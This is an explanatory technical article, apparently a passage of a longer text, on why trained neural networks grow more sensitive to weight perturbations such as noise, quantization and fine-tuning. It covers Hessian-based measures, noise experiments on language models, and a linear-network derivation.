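# How sensitivity of trained neural networks to weight perturbation grows with training length

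## What it means for a network to be sensitive to changes in its weights

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights. Changing a trained network's weights changes its output, usually for the worse. Such a change is called a weight perturbation, and the network's sensitivity is how much its error rises under a perturbation of a given kind and size. Several studies have found that sensitivity grows with training, even as the unperturbed network improves. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, called this growth progressive sensitivity.

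The effect matters in practice because developers usually change a large network's weights after its main training, by training it further on a narrower task or by rounding the weights to save memory. Both perturbations can damage what the network already does well, but only further training can also teach it a new skill.

### Training, checkpoints and schedules

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a dataset. For a language model, the loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. At each training step, the optimizer uses a small batch of data to compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights roughly the opposite way, and the learning rate sets how far they move. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

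Developers first pretrain a language model on a large, general collection of text, and the number of tokens it processes in this stage is its token budget. Budgets have grown quickly. Springer and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Meta trained Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 times that ratio, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, more than 90 times. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Post-training quantization stores the finished weights in fewer bits. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which each group of weights has its own step, equal to its largest weight divided by 2ᴺ − 1 for N bits, and every weight moves to the nearest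 multiple of that step. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.3, the step is 0.02, so rounding shifts each weight by up to 0.01. Because the step depends on the largest weight, one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group.

The learning rate usually follows one of two schedules during training. Both begin with a short warmup, in which the rate climbs to its peak. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate along a cosine curve until the planned last step, so the length of the run has to be chosen in advance. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that a model that resumes training after the curve has ended does worse than one whose curve had the right length from the start. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule instead holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end.

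The learning-rate schedule determines which checkpoints researchers can fairly compare. Two checkpoints from a single cosine run differ in both the number of tokens processed and the current learning rate, so either could explain a difference in sensitivity. Springer and colleagues avoided this in their controlled experiments by training a separate model for each token budget and lowering the learning rate to zero every time. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute, used for the LLM-jp-4 family of language models. Whenever the developers needed a finished checkpoint, they branched off the constant-rate run and lowered the rate only on the branch, while the main run continued. The branches share the same warmup and constant-rate run but leave that run at different points.

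Suppose a researcher makes the same small change to the weights of an early and a late checkpoint of one network. To determine which checkpoint's loss increases more, the researcher needs a formula for the loss near a checkpoint and a definition of "the same change".

### The loss near a checkpoint

Write θ for the weights, L(θ) for the loss and Δ for the perturbation, a list of small changes with one entry per weight. For small Δ,

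L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient at θ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The term gᵀΔ measures the slope of the loss in the direction of the change, and ½ΔᵀHΔ measures its curvature in that direction. At an exact minimum the slope is zero, so the rise in loss comes only from curvature.

Most work on the subject drops the gradient term. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, justify this on the grounds that long pretraining leaves the gradient small. However, *VisionMX* (2026), a study of quantization for vision models, notes that pretraining alone does not guarantee a zero gradient. Whether the term matters depends on the kind of perturbation.

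When random noise with mean zero is added to the weights, the gradient term in the loss change averages to zero, whether or not the checkpoint is at a minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives this and shows that it fails for the most harmful perturbation. For a perturbation of length ρ, the gradient term can add as much as ρ‖g‖ to the loss, while curvature adds at most ½ρ²λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of H. The gradient therefore matters more when ρ is below 2‖g‖/λmax, and a test of worst-case sensitivity at those lengths mostly measures the gradient.

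Rounding and fine-tuning change the weights in ways that are neither random nor worst-case, so the size of the gradient term has to be measured. Hu and colleagues rounded all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, to 4 bits. The loss rose by 0.100, and the gradient term accounted for 0.0009 of this, under one per cent. They then moved the weights only part of the way towards their rounded values. At a hundredth of the distance the gradient term was about half of the rise, and at a thousandth it was 94 per cent. This is what the expansion predicts, because the gradient term shrinks in proportion to the distance and the curvature term shrinks with its square.

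In the figures from Hu and colleagues, the true curvature along the rounding direction seems to have predicted the rise in loss to within about ten per cent, at least for this one model and rounding method. If the loss were purely quadratic, the measured rise minus the gradient term, divided by the square of the fraction of the distance moved, would be constant. It is close to constant, with values of 0.092 at a hundredth of the distance, 0.091 at a tenth and 0.099 at the full distance. Hu and colleagues conclude that rounding carries the weights beyond the region where any second-order formula holds, but their figures do not really support this. Their prediction probably failed because of their substitute for the Hessian, which they built from squared gradients and entered with a negative sign, so that it predicted a tiny fall in loss.

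The approximation is less accurate in some cases. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) examines quantization methods that round some weights and then adjust the others to compensate. As the adjustments accumulate, the weights drift from their trained values, and the gradient can become too large to ignore even if it was negligible at the start. For fine-tuning, Watts and colleagues compared the quadratic prediction with the measured loss on models of 60 million weights. The prediction was usually too high, and the gap grew with the fine-tuning learning rate and the token budget. In that setting, curvature is more safely treated as a rough upper bound on the damage than as a prediction of it.

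### Random, worst-case and directional sensitivity

With the gradient term gone, the damage is ½ΔᵀHΔ, and its size depends on where Δ points. The Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along each of which the loss has a definite curvature, the eigenvalue λᵢ. If aᵢ is the part of the perturbation that lies along the i-th eigenvector, then

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … ).

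All three common measures of sensitivity follow from this sum.

**Random noise.** Suppose we add an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight. Each aᵢ² then averages σ², whichever way the eigenvectors point, so the average damage is ½σ²(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) = ½σ²·tr(H), where tr(H), the sum of the eigenvalues, is the Hessian trace.

For a weight perturbation of fixed length ρ, the second-order term in the loss change is largest when the perturbation lies entirely along the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. The term then equals ½ρ²λmax. λmax is usually called sharpness, although some authors use that word for the trace or for other measures.

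Fine-tuning or rounding changes the weights by a particular Δ. Watts and colleagues define the directional curvature along Δ as κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖². The damage is then ½‖Δ‖²κ, or half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. κ is an average of the eigenvalues of H, weighted by how much of the movement lies along each eigenvector, so it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, λmax.

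These measures can differ widely even in a network with three weights. If the Hessian eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 1, and σ = 0.1, the trace is 102 and noise raises the loss by an average of ½ × 0.01 × 102 = 0.51, nearly all of it from the one steep direction. The noise has a mean squared length of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, or a root-mean-square length of about 0.17. A worst-case change of that length raises the loss by ½ × 0.03 × 100 = 1.5, about three times the average for noise. A change of the same length along one of the flat directions raises it by 0.015, a hundredth of the worst case.

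With only three weights, the gap between the worst direction and a random one stays small, because a random change puts on average a third of its squared length into the steep direction. With D weights, the share is 1/D. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, give the increase in loss from a change of length ρ at a minimum as ρ²tr(H)/(2D) on average for a random direction and ρ²λmax/2 for the worst direction, a ratio of D·λmax/tr(H). If a network has a million weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at 0.0001, the trace is about 200 and the worst direction raises the loss some 500,000 times as much as a typical random one.

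Measurements on real networks also show a wide gap between the effects of random and harmful weight changes. In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024), random noise needed roughly a hundred times the norm of a change chosen to increase the loss to raise the training loss to a similar level. If the loss were quadratic over that range, the harmful change would raise it about ten thousand times as much as random noise of the same norm. The harmful direction came from the gradient, which only approximates the worst case, so the real gap may be wider.

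A result about one kind of sensitivity may not hold for another. Training could raise λmax a great deal but barely change the trace, if the trace is spread over millions of small eigenvalues. It could also plausibly raise the trace without changing λmax, because the learning rate tends to hold λmax near a ceiling of 2 divided by the learning rate. Fine-tuning may move the weights mainly along flat directions, and then neither λmax nor the trace would be a good guide to the damage it does.

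The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write out. Curvature along a single direction v can be found with only two gradient computations, one a small step forward along v and one a small step back. Dividing the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the two points gives the product Hv, from which κ follows directly. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this method on language models of up to 100 billion weights. The same operation gives the trace, which equals the average of vᵀHv over random Gaussian directions v. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) uses this identity to describe the trace as average curvature. Granziol and Juarev also found that a popular shortcut, which treats blocks of weights as if they did not interact, can have an error as large as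 the quantity it estimates.

### When two changes are the same size

Comparisons between checkpoints hold the perturbation fixed, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose a toy network with two weights a and b multiplies its input by a·b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and have zero loss. At these minima the trace of the Hessian is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Under noise of fixed σ, the second network would therefore look about fifty times more sensitive. In real networks, too, one layer can be scaled up and the next scaled down without changing what the network computes.

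One remedy is to scale the noise to each weight's magnitude, which makes the average damage in the toy network the same for both settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues call measures of this type adaptive sharpness, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) applies the same scaling to the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Springer and colleagues instead scaled their noise to the spread of the weights before training, so every checkpoint receives noise of the same absolute size. If weights grow during training, proportional noise grows with them, and a late checkpoint receives a larger absolute disturbance than an early one. Noise of fixed absolute size becomes smaller relative to the weights, so it is a milder test of the late checkpoint. A claim that sensitivity rises with training is most convincing when it holds under both kinds of noise.

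### The untouched loss, the rise and the total

The loss of the untouched model, the rise in loss that a perturbation causes, and the total loss afterwards are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the rise. What a user of the modified model experiences is the total, which is the sum of the other two. Some made-up figures show how they can part company:

| Token budget | Untouched loss | Rise after a fixed perturbation | Total loss |
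|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.60 | 0.05 | 3.65 |
| 2× | 3.40 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| 4× | 3.30 | 0.25 | 3.55 |
| 8× | 3.25 | 0.50 | 3.75 |

As training continues, the unperturbed model's loss falls, but perturbing its weights raises the loss by a growing amount. The perturbed model's loss is the sum of the unperturbed loss and this increase. It falls at first, then climbs once further training adds more to the increase than it takes off the unperturbed loss. Springer and colleagues observed this U-shape after adding noise to small language models. They use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for the stretch in which more pretraining improves the base model but makes it worse after modification.

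Progressive sensitivity can occur without catastrophic overtraining. If the perturbation in the table is half as long and the loss is quadratic, the rise in loss shrinks to a quarter. The totals become 3.61, 3.43, 3.36 and 3.38, so the best budget moves from 2× to 4× even though the curvature is the same. With a small enough perturbation, the total would keep falling over the whole range, and a researcher who looked only at the modified models would see no harm from longer training, even though sensitivity had grown tenfold.

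Springer and colleagues report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A rise of 0.1 in loss adds fewer points of perplexity to a good model than to a poor one, because it multiplies a smaller starting perplexity. If perturbation raises perplexity by more points at later checkpoints, even though they start with lower perplexity, then it must also raise their loss by more. But sensitivity measured by loss can grow even when the increase in perplexity stays the same across checkpoints.

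## Noise and curvature measured across training checkpoints

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to add noise to the weights of a copy of the network and see how much worse it performs. A researcher computes a checkpoint's loss on text held out from training, adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, and computes the loss on the same text again. The difference in loss, averaged over several random draws of the noise, is the checkpoint's sensitivity at that noise level. The researcher then repeats the procedure on other checkpoints at the same noise level.

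The test takes little compute because each draw needs one forward pass over the text and no gradients. The gradient term averages to zero only over many draws, so a few draws can give a misleading result if the gradient is large. To remove this term, each draw can be tested twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted, and the two losses averaged. The slope raises one loss by as much as it lowers the other, so its effect cancels.

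The rise in loss from very small noise is hard to distinguish from the variation between random draws, while large noise moves the weights outside the region where curvature describes the loss. The test is also a poor measure of worst-case sensitivity, because only a tiny part of each random perturbation lies along any one steep direction.

### Estimating curvature without the whole Hessian

For small noise, the average increase in loss is ½σ²·tr(H), so a researcher can estimate the trace instead of adding noise. In the Hutchinson estimator, the researcher draws a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then computes Hv from gradients and multiplies to get vᵀHv. This product is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of weights. Because vᵢvⱼ averages one when i = j and zero otherwise, the average of vᵀHv is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the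 trace.

The entries of v can be Gaussian, or +1 and −1 with equal probability. With ±1 entries, vᵢ² always equals one, so the Hessian's diagonal contributes its exact value and only the off-diagonal entries cause error. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) recommends ±1 entries for this reason when the Hessian is sparse or close to diagonal.

The number of vectors the estimate needs depends on the eigenvalues. With Gaussian entries, the variance of vᵀHv is 2(λ₁² + λ₂² + …). For the three-weight network described earlier, with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 141 around a trace of 102, so reducing the error to ten per cent takes about 190 vectors. If the trace is the sum of a million equal eigenvalues, a single vector gives an error of about 0.14 per cent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) assumes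 that the moments of the eigenvalue distribution stay the same as the number of weights grows. The relative error then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weights, so large networks can need fewer vectors than small ones.

The same products can also be used to estimate the curvature for each weight, which is a diagonal entry of the Hessian. Each estimate is an entry of v multiplied by the matching entry of Hv. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) tried this on a layer of 589,824 weights in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. The estimates from a single random vector showed the same main pattern as those from 5,000 vectors, with some extra noise.

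The amount of computation depends mainly on the amount of data. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes trace estimates for networks trained on molecules written as strings of characters. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 50,000 training sequences and split them into batches of 128. For each random vector, processing the whole sample takes about 390 products Hv, each requiring roughly as much computation as two gradients. The noise test would need only 390 forward passes per draw.

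When comparing checkpoints, it helps to reuse the same data and random vectors so that sampling noise affects them all alike. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* does this for a 70-million-weight model from the Pythia family, trained on different fractions of its dataset. Even a precise trace is an incomplete measure of curvature, because away from a minimum some eigenvalues are negative and cancel positive ones in the sum. A network with eigenvalues 5 and −5 has a trace of zero even though its loss surface is far from flat.

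Power iteration estimates λmax, the largest eigenvalue of H, by repeatedly multiplying a random vector v by H and rescaling it to length one. Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate and vᵀHv approaches λmax. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 1, one step shrinks the second part a hundredfold relative to the first. If they are 100 and 95, the same reduction takes about 90 steps. The estimate of λmax is nearly right much sooner, since any mixture of the two directions has a curvature between 95 and 100. If a negative eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, power iteration converges to that eigenvalue instead. It also gives only one number, so it would miss a rise in millions of small eigenvalues.

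Researchers also plot the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the weight space. They choose directions u and w and compute the loss at θ + αu + βw for a grid of values of α and β. A 51 by 51 grid takes 2,601 evaluations of the loss. Unlike a Hessian estimate, the slice covers long distances, so it can reveal a steep rise in loss some distance from the checkpoint. But it covers only two directions. In the earlier example of a million weights with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at 0.0001, a random direction has an average curvature of about 0.0002, so a slice along two random directions would look almost perfectly flat.

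### The Gaussian-noise experiment

Springer and colleagues used the noise test to look for progressive sensitivity. They trained language models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, excluding token embeddings, and three, six and nine layers. The training budgets were 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. Every run used the AdamW optimizer, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which steadily shrinks the weights. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of each run, then followed a cosine curve to zero.

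All the models therefore finished at the same learning rate, but the longer runs spent more steps at every learning rate, including the low ones near the end. The training budgets were also large for models of this size, so the experiment compares long training with very long training. The 30-million-weight model received between about 130 and 4,300 tokens per weight, and even its shortest run used more than six times the 20 tokens per weight that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

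Springer and colleagues then added noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of γ times the spread of that layer's weights at initialization. This accounts for some layers having much larger weights than others, while keeping the noise fixed across training budgets.

For each fixed γ, the rise in C4 perplexity caused by the noise grew monotonically with the token budget, while the untouched model's perplexity fell. The noisy model's perplexity is the sum of the two, and it followed the U-shape described earlier. Larger noise raised perplexity more, and this effect grew faster with training, so the noisy model's perplexity reached its minimum at a smaller budget, as in the earlier made-up figures.

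The noise results cover only the 30-million-weight model, and the additional results for the other two sizes concern fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues present the noise results as curves, without giving perplexity values in the text. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the trend in one small model, but weaker evidence for the trend's magnitude or how it changes with model size.

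Curvature also seems to explain only part of the damage. Springer and colleagues measured the loss along one random noise direction for models with 30 million weights trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and compared it with the quadratic prediction from the Hessian. The prediction matched the true loss very near the checkpoint, but farther away the true loss was substantially higher. The same happened along the straight line from each model to a version fine-tuned on AG News, a dataset of news articles.

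Watts and colleagues found the opposite on their 60-million-weight models, where the quadratic prediction usually overstated the damage from fine-tuning. The quadratic formula can evidently err in either direction once the weights have moved a realistic distance, so a researcher who treats curvature as an upper bound on damage may underestimate it. The noise test avoids this problem because it measures the damage directly at the distance of interest.

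### Rescaling the weights

Hessian measures face an older objection, which the earlier toy network, f(x) = abx, shows in its simplest form. Multiplying a by some number c and dividing b by c does not change the function, but it does change the Hessian, which at any minimum, where ab = 1, is

H = [ b²  1 ; 1  a² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction that trades a against b, along which the function does not change. The other eigenvalue is both the sharpness and the trace, and a large enough c makes it as large as we like.

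Dinh and colleagues (2017) argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a flat minimum and a sharp one can compute the same function in a deep network, and so must perform equally well on new data. This challenged the belief, held by many researchers at the time, that flat minima explain why trained networks perform well on new data. They extended the argument to weight normalization, which stores the length and direction of a weight vector separately. With this normalization, every minimum computes the same function as one that is arbitrarily sharp and one that is arbitrarily flat.

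*Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) later confirmed this in practice by applying the rescaling to a trained two-layer network, which changed the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the network's predictions. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that in a network made only of matrix multiplications, the sharpness of a minimum can be arbitrarily high if one matrix has a small enough norm. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that the same rescaling can change a nonzero gradient to almost any size, so the gradient is no more reliable than the Hessian in this respect.

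*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) offers a partial answer. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and rescaling the weights changes that penalty. Keeping the whole model unchanged requires rescaling the penalty too, and the two changes cancel in the paper's measure of fit. This matters for checkpoint comparisons because nobody deliberately rescales a layer between checkpoints. When all the runs share a training recipe, the recipe limits how far apart a and b can drift but does not stop them drifting, so part of a measured rise in curvature could still come from a change of scale.

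Some researchers have looked for measures that rescaling cannot affect. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the smallest trace that any such rescaling can reach. In the toy network this is 2, reached at a = b = 1, whatever values a and b had before rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a linear change of coordinates can set the trace to any value without changing the proportions between the eigenvalues, so it measures the shape of the eigenvalue distribution instead. Neither method directly measures how much damage noise does. Doubling every eigenvalue, for example, doubles the damage from small noise of a given size but does not change the shape of the distribution.

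The rescaling objection is therefore strongest against using curvature to predict performance on new data, because two networks that compute the same function must get the same score. It is weaker against using curvature to measure sensitivity, because those networks can still differ in how much a given weight change degrades their performance, as the two settings of the toy network did. Rescaling does, however, raise doubt about whether noise of a fixed absolute size resembles the weight changes that matter in practice.

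Whether noise should be proportional to the weights or fixed in absolute size depends on the modification it is meant to imitate. Rounding steps scale with the largest weight in a group, so proportional noise imitates rounding better. For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues measured how far the weights of the 30-million-weight models moved. The distance was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, which favours noise of a fixed absolute size.

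### Weight growth and normalization layers

Normalization layers complicate the comparison further. Such a layer divides its input by the input's overall size. If it acts directly on the output of a weight matrix W, multiplying W by c leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvature of the loss with respect to W by c². If the norm of W doubles during training and nothing else changes, noise of fixed absolute size does a quarter of the damage it did before, while noise proportional to the norm of W does the same damage.

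Weight growth in such layers cannot explain the result of Springer and colleagues, because it would have made their fixed noise less harmful at later checkpoints. Shrinking weights could explain some of it. *Flatness is a False Friend* predicts for similar reasons that penalties on large weights should raise measures based on the Hessian. In the toy network, however, the trace equals a² + b², so a penalty on large weights pushes the network towards its flattest minimum. Real networks contain both kinds of structure. In most transformers, the normalization acts on a running sum of many layers' outputs, so rescaling a single matrix does change the function. Only measurement can show which effect is larger, and researchers should report the weight norms alongside the damage.

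### Noise scaled to the current weights

Some studies scale the noise to the checkpoint's current weights. Watts and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each layer, scaled to a fixed fraction of the layer's norm, between 0.9 and 2.5 per cent. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, used the same kind of noise over a much wider range, from 0.2 to 56 per cent, and averaged three draws per checkpoint. They found that noise below about 2 per cent raised the loss by no more than the variation between seeds. Most of Watts and colleagues' range lies below that level, so small differences in their noise results may only reflect variation between seeds, although the two studies trained different models.

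Scaling the noise layer by layer protects against the rescaling of whole layers, but not of single neurons. In a ReLU layer with a thousand neurons, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The layer norms barely change, and so the noise stays about the same. But the neuron's output is ten times larger, so noise on its outgoing weights does about a hundred times as much damage.

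Li and colleagues compared two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon, which makes each update to a weight matrix equally large along all its principal directions. They trained models with 30 to 600 million weights on between 5 and 2,560 tokens per weight, using a WSD schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. Noise raised the loss of the Muon models more than that of the AdamW models at every token budget, and the difference grew with the budget at every noise level.

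The growing difference supports progressive sensitivity under proportional noise, but only for Muon, and only indirectly. If noise raises the AdamW models' loss at all, the rise for Muon must be at least as large as the difference between the two rises, so Muon's minimum possible sensitivity grows with that difference. The difference does not show how the AdamW models' sensitivity changed with training. Li and colleagues also tuned the peak learning rate separately for each budget. For AdamW models with 60 million weights, the best rate fell from 0.056 at 5 tokens per weight to 0.01 at 2,560. The learning rate therefore varied along with the token count, and lower learning rates can permit higher curvature.

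A reverse version of the test measured how much noise each checkpoint could take before its loss rose by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. This avoids choosing a noise level that barely affects one checkpoint and ruins another. The AdamW model tolerated more noise than the Muon model in all 36 combinations of model size and token budget, by a median factor of 1.4. If the increase in loss grows with the square of the noise, the same noise raises the Muon model's loss by about twice as much.

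The more sensitive model can still have the lower loss after noise is added. Muon reached a lower loss before any noise, and at small training budgets this advantage outweighed the extra damage. At large budgets, the AdamW model usually had the lower loss after noise. The crossover came at a smaller budget under stronger noise, much like the turning point in the experiment of Springer and colleagues. For models with 100 million weights, it fell from 160 tokens per weight with noise at 5 per cent of the norm to 10 tokens per weight with noise at 20 per cent.

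Li and colleagues propose another measure that requires no noise. Their margin-to-spread ratio uses the scores a language model gives to every possible next token. It is the margin between the correct token's score and the average score of the other tokens, divided by the standard deviation of those other scores. Across 72 checkpoints, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise a checkpoint could tolerate. They explain the link in a network with a single weight matrix, where random noise leaves the average margin unchanged but makes individual margins vary more. A wrong answer is then more likely to score higher than the right one if the margin was small before the noise was added.

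This ratio depends only on the network's outputs, so rescaling a and b cannot change it. For the same reason, it cannot show that one of two rescaled copies is more fragile under noise of fixed absolute size. It takes little compute and is a useful check on models trained in similar ways, but it cannot replace perturbing the weights.

### Loss, perplexity and changed predictions

The scale used to measure the damage can also reverse a comparison between checkpoints. The invented figures below describe an early checkpoint and two possible versions of a later one.

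| Checkpoint | Untouched loss | Rise in loss | Rise as share of untouched loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.60 | 0.100 | 2.8% | 3.8 |
| Late, version A | 3.20 | 0.095 | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| Late, version B | 3.20 | 0.110 | 3.4% | 2.9 |

Version A is less sensitive than the early checkpoint when sensitivity is measured by the rise in loss, but more sensitive when that rise is divided by the unperturbed loss. The unperturbed loss shrinks as training continues, so dividing by it makes sensitivity more likely to appear to grow. Version B is more sensitive than the early checkpoint by both of these measures, but less sensitive when measured by the rise in perplexity points.

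Perplexity points are the stricter scale. In this example, the late checkpoint's loss must rise about 1.5 times as much as the early checkpoint's before its perplexity rises by more points. Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity grew even on this scale. A ratio of perplexities would avoid the problem, since its logarithm is the rise in loss.

An average over a dataset can also hide changes in individual predictions. In an experiment reported in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers perturbed a checkpoint's weights by 10⁻⁵, then continued training both the original and the perturbed copy. After 200 steps, the two had similar losses on held-out data but disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases and on 16.2 per cent of benchmark answers.

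This kind of sensitivity was concentrated in certain windows of training. The finding is consistent with the steady growth that Springer and colleagues observed, because the experiment measures how a disturbance spreads through further training, while the noise test measures the immediate damage to the loss. A checkpoint can therefore look robust by its loss and still give many different answers after a tiny disturbance and a little more training.

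## How learning more singular values adds sensitivity in a linear network

The noise tests show that sensitivity grows with training, but not why. Springer and colleagues propose an explanation in a network simple enough to solve by hand. It has two layers that each only multiply their input by a matrix, so the output for an input x is W₁W₂x. The network is trained to make the product W₁W₂ equal to a fixed d × d target matrix A. It learns A one component at a time, and each component it learns increases the damage that noise can do.

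The components come from the singular value decomposition, which writes A as UΣVᵀ. Multiplying by A rotates or reflects the input (Vᵀ), stretches it by a different factor along each axis (Σ), and rotates or reflects the result (U). The stretch factors σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σd are the entries of the diagonal matrix Σ and are called the singular values. A large singular value means that one pattern in the input has a strong effect on one pattern in the output.

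If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the average squared error is

L = ‖W₁W₂ − A‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Rotations do not change this sum. When W₁W₂ has the same singular directions as A, the loss is therefore the sum of the squared gaps between their singular values.

### Why the largest values come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of such networks exactly for weights that start small and line up with the singular directions of A. Each singular value then evolves independently of the others. Let a and b be the weights of the two layers along one direction, and s the singular value they have to reproduce. For a small learning rate,

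τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the time scale. Each layer's rate of change contains the other layer's weight as a factor, so two tiny weights grow very slowly at first. The quantity a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Weights that start small therefore stay almost equal in size, and the layers are then said to be balanced.

With a = b, the product u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). It grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ while it is small and levels off as it approaches s. A direction with a singular value of 4 has four times the exponential growth rate of one with a singular value of 1. Saxe and colleagues conclude that the time needed to learn a singular value is inversely proportional to its size, apart from a logarithmic factor.

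If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and every product starts at one millionth, the products reach half their final size after about 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 and 13.1 units of τ. A product with singular value s takes 2.2/s units to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its final size. That is 0.55 units for the first value and 4.4 for the last, so each value is almost fully learned before the next begins to rise. If the products start at 0.01 instead, the climbs begin sooner but take just as long, so they overlap. The steps are therefore distinct only when the initial weights are small.

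A network with one layer learns all the singular values together rather than in this order. Its weight u along each direction follows τ du/dt = s − u, where s is the target, so at any given time every singular value has reached the same fraction of its target.

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, made precise the idea that the network learns its singular values one at a time. They shrank the initial weights towards zero and rescaled time to offset the resulting delay in learning. In this limit, each singular value jumps from zero to its final size at a time proportional to 1/σᵢ. Between the k-th jump and the next, the network computes the best fit using only k components. They also proved a version of this result for gradient descent with finite steps, provided the steps are small compared with the gaps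 between the singular values.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that inputs are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real data. Gidel and colleagues assume only that the correlations among the inputs have nearly the same principal directions as the correlations between inputs and outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 violate this weaker assumption by about 0.03, and ImageNet violates it by 0.17. All three violate the original assumption by about 0.7.

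### The expected loss under noise

Suppose training has reached a plateau where the network has learned only the n largest singular values. Its singular value matrix is then Σₙ, which is Σ with every entry after the n-th set to zero. When the layers are balanced, each contributes the square root of every learned singular value, so W₁ = U√Σₙ and W₂ = √ΣₙVᵀ. The squared norm of each layer is therefore Sₙ = σ₁ + … + σₙ.

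Now add a noise matrix to each layer, Z₁ to the first and Z₂ to the second, with independent entries of mean zero and variance γ². The product becomes

(W₁ + Z₁)(W₂ + Z₂) = W₁W₂ + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂.

The three noise terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so their average squared sizes simply add to the loss that was there before. An entry of Z₁W₂ is a sum of d noise values, each multiplied by a weight from one column of W₂, and its variance is γ² times the squared norm of that column. Adding up the columns and then the d rows gives dγ²Sₙ. The term W₁Z₂ contributes the same amount. Each of the d² entries of Z₁Z₂ is a sum of d products of two noise values, with variance γ⁴ per product, which makes d³γ⁴ in all. The expected loss after noise is therefore

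(σₙ₊₁² + … + σd²) + 2dγ²(σ₁ + … + σₙ) + d³γ⁴.

The first term is the loss of the unperturbed network, and the other two are the increase caused by noise. Only the middle term grows with training. Along a direction the network has not learned, both layers have zero weights, so noise in one layer is multiplied by zero in the other, and only the small product of the two noises reaches the output. To learn a singular value σ, the network has to raise both weights to √σ, and noise in either layer then reaches the output multiplied by the other layer's weight.

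Learning the n-th value removes σₙ² from the untouched loss and adds 2dγ²σₙ to the rise, so the loss after noise changes by

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

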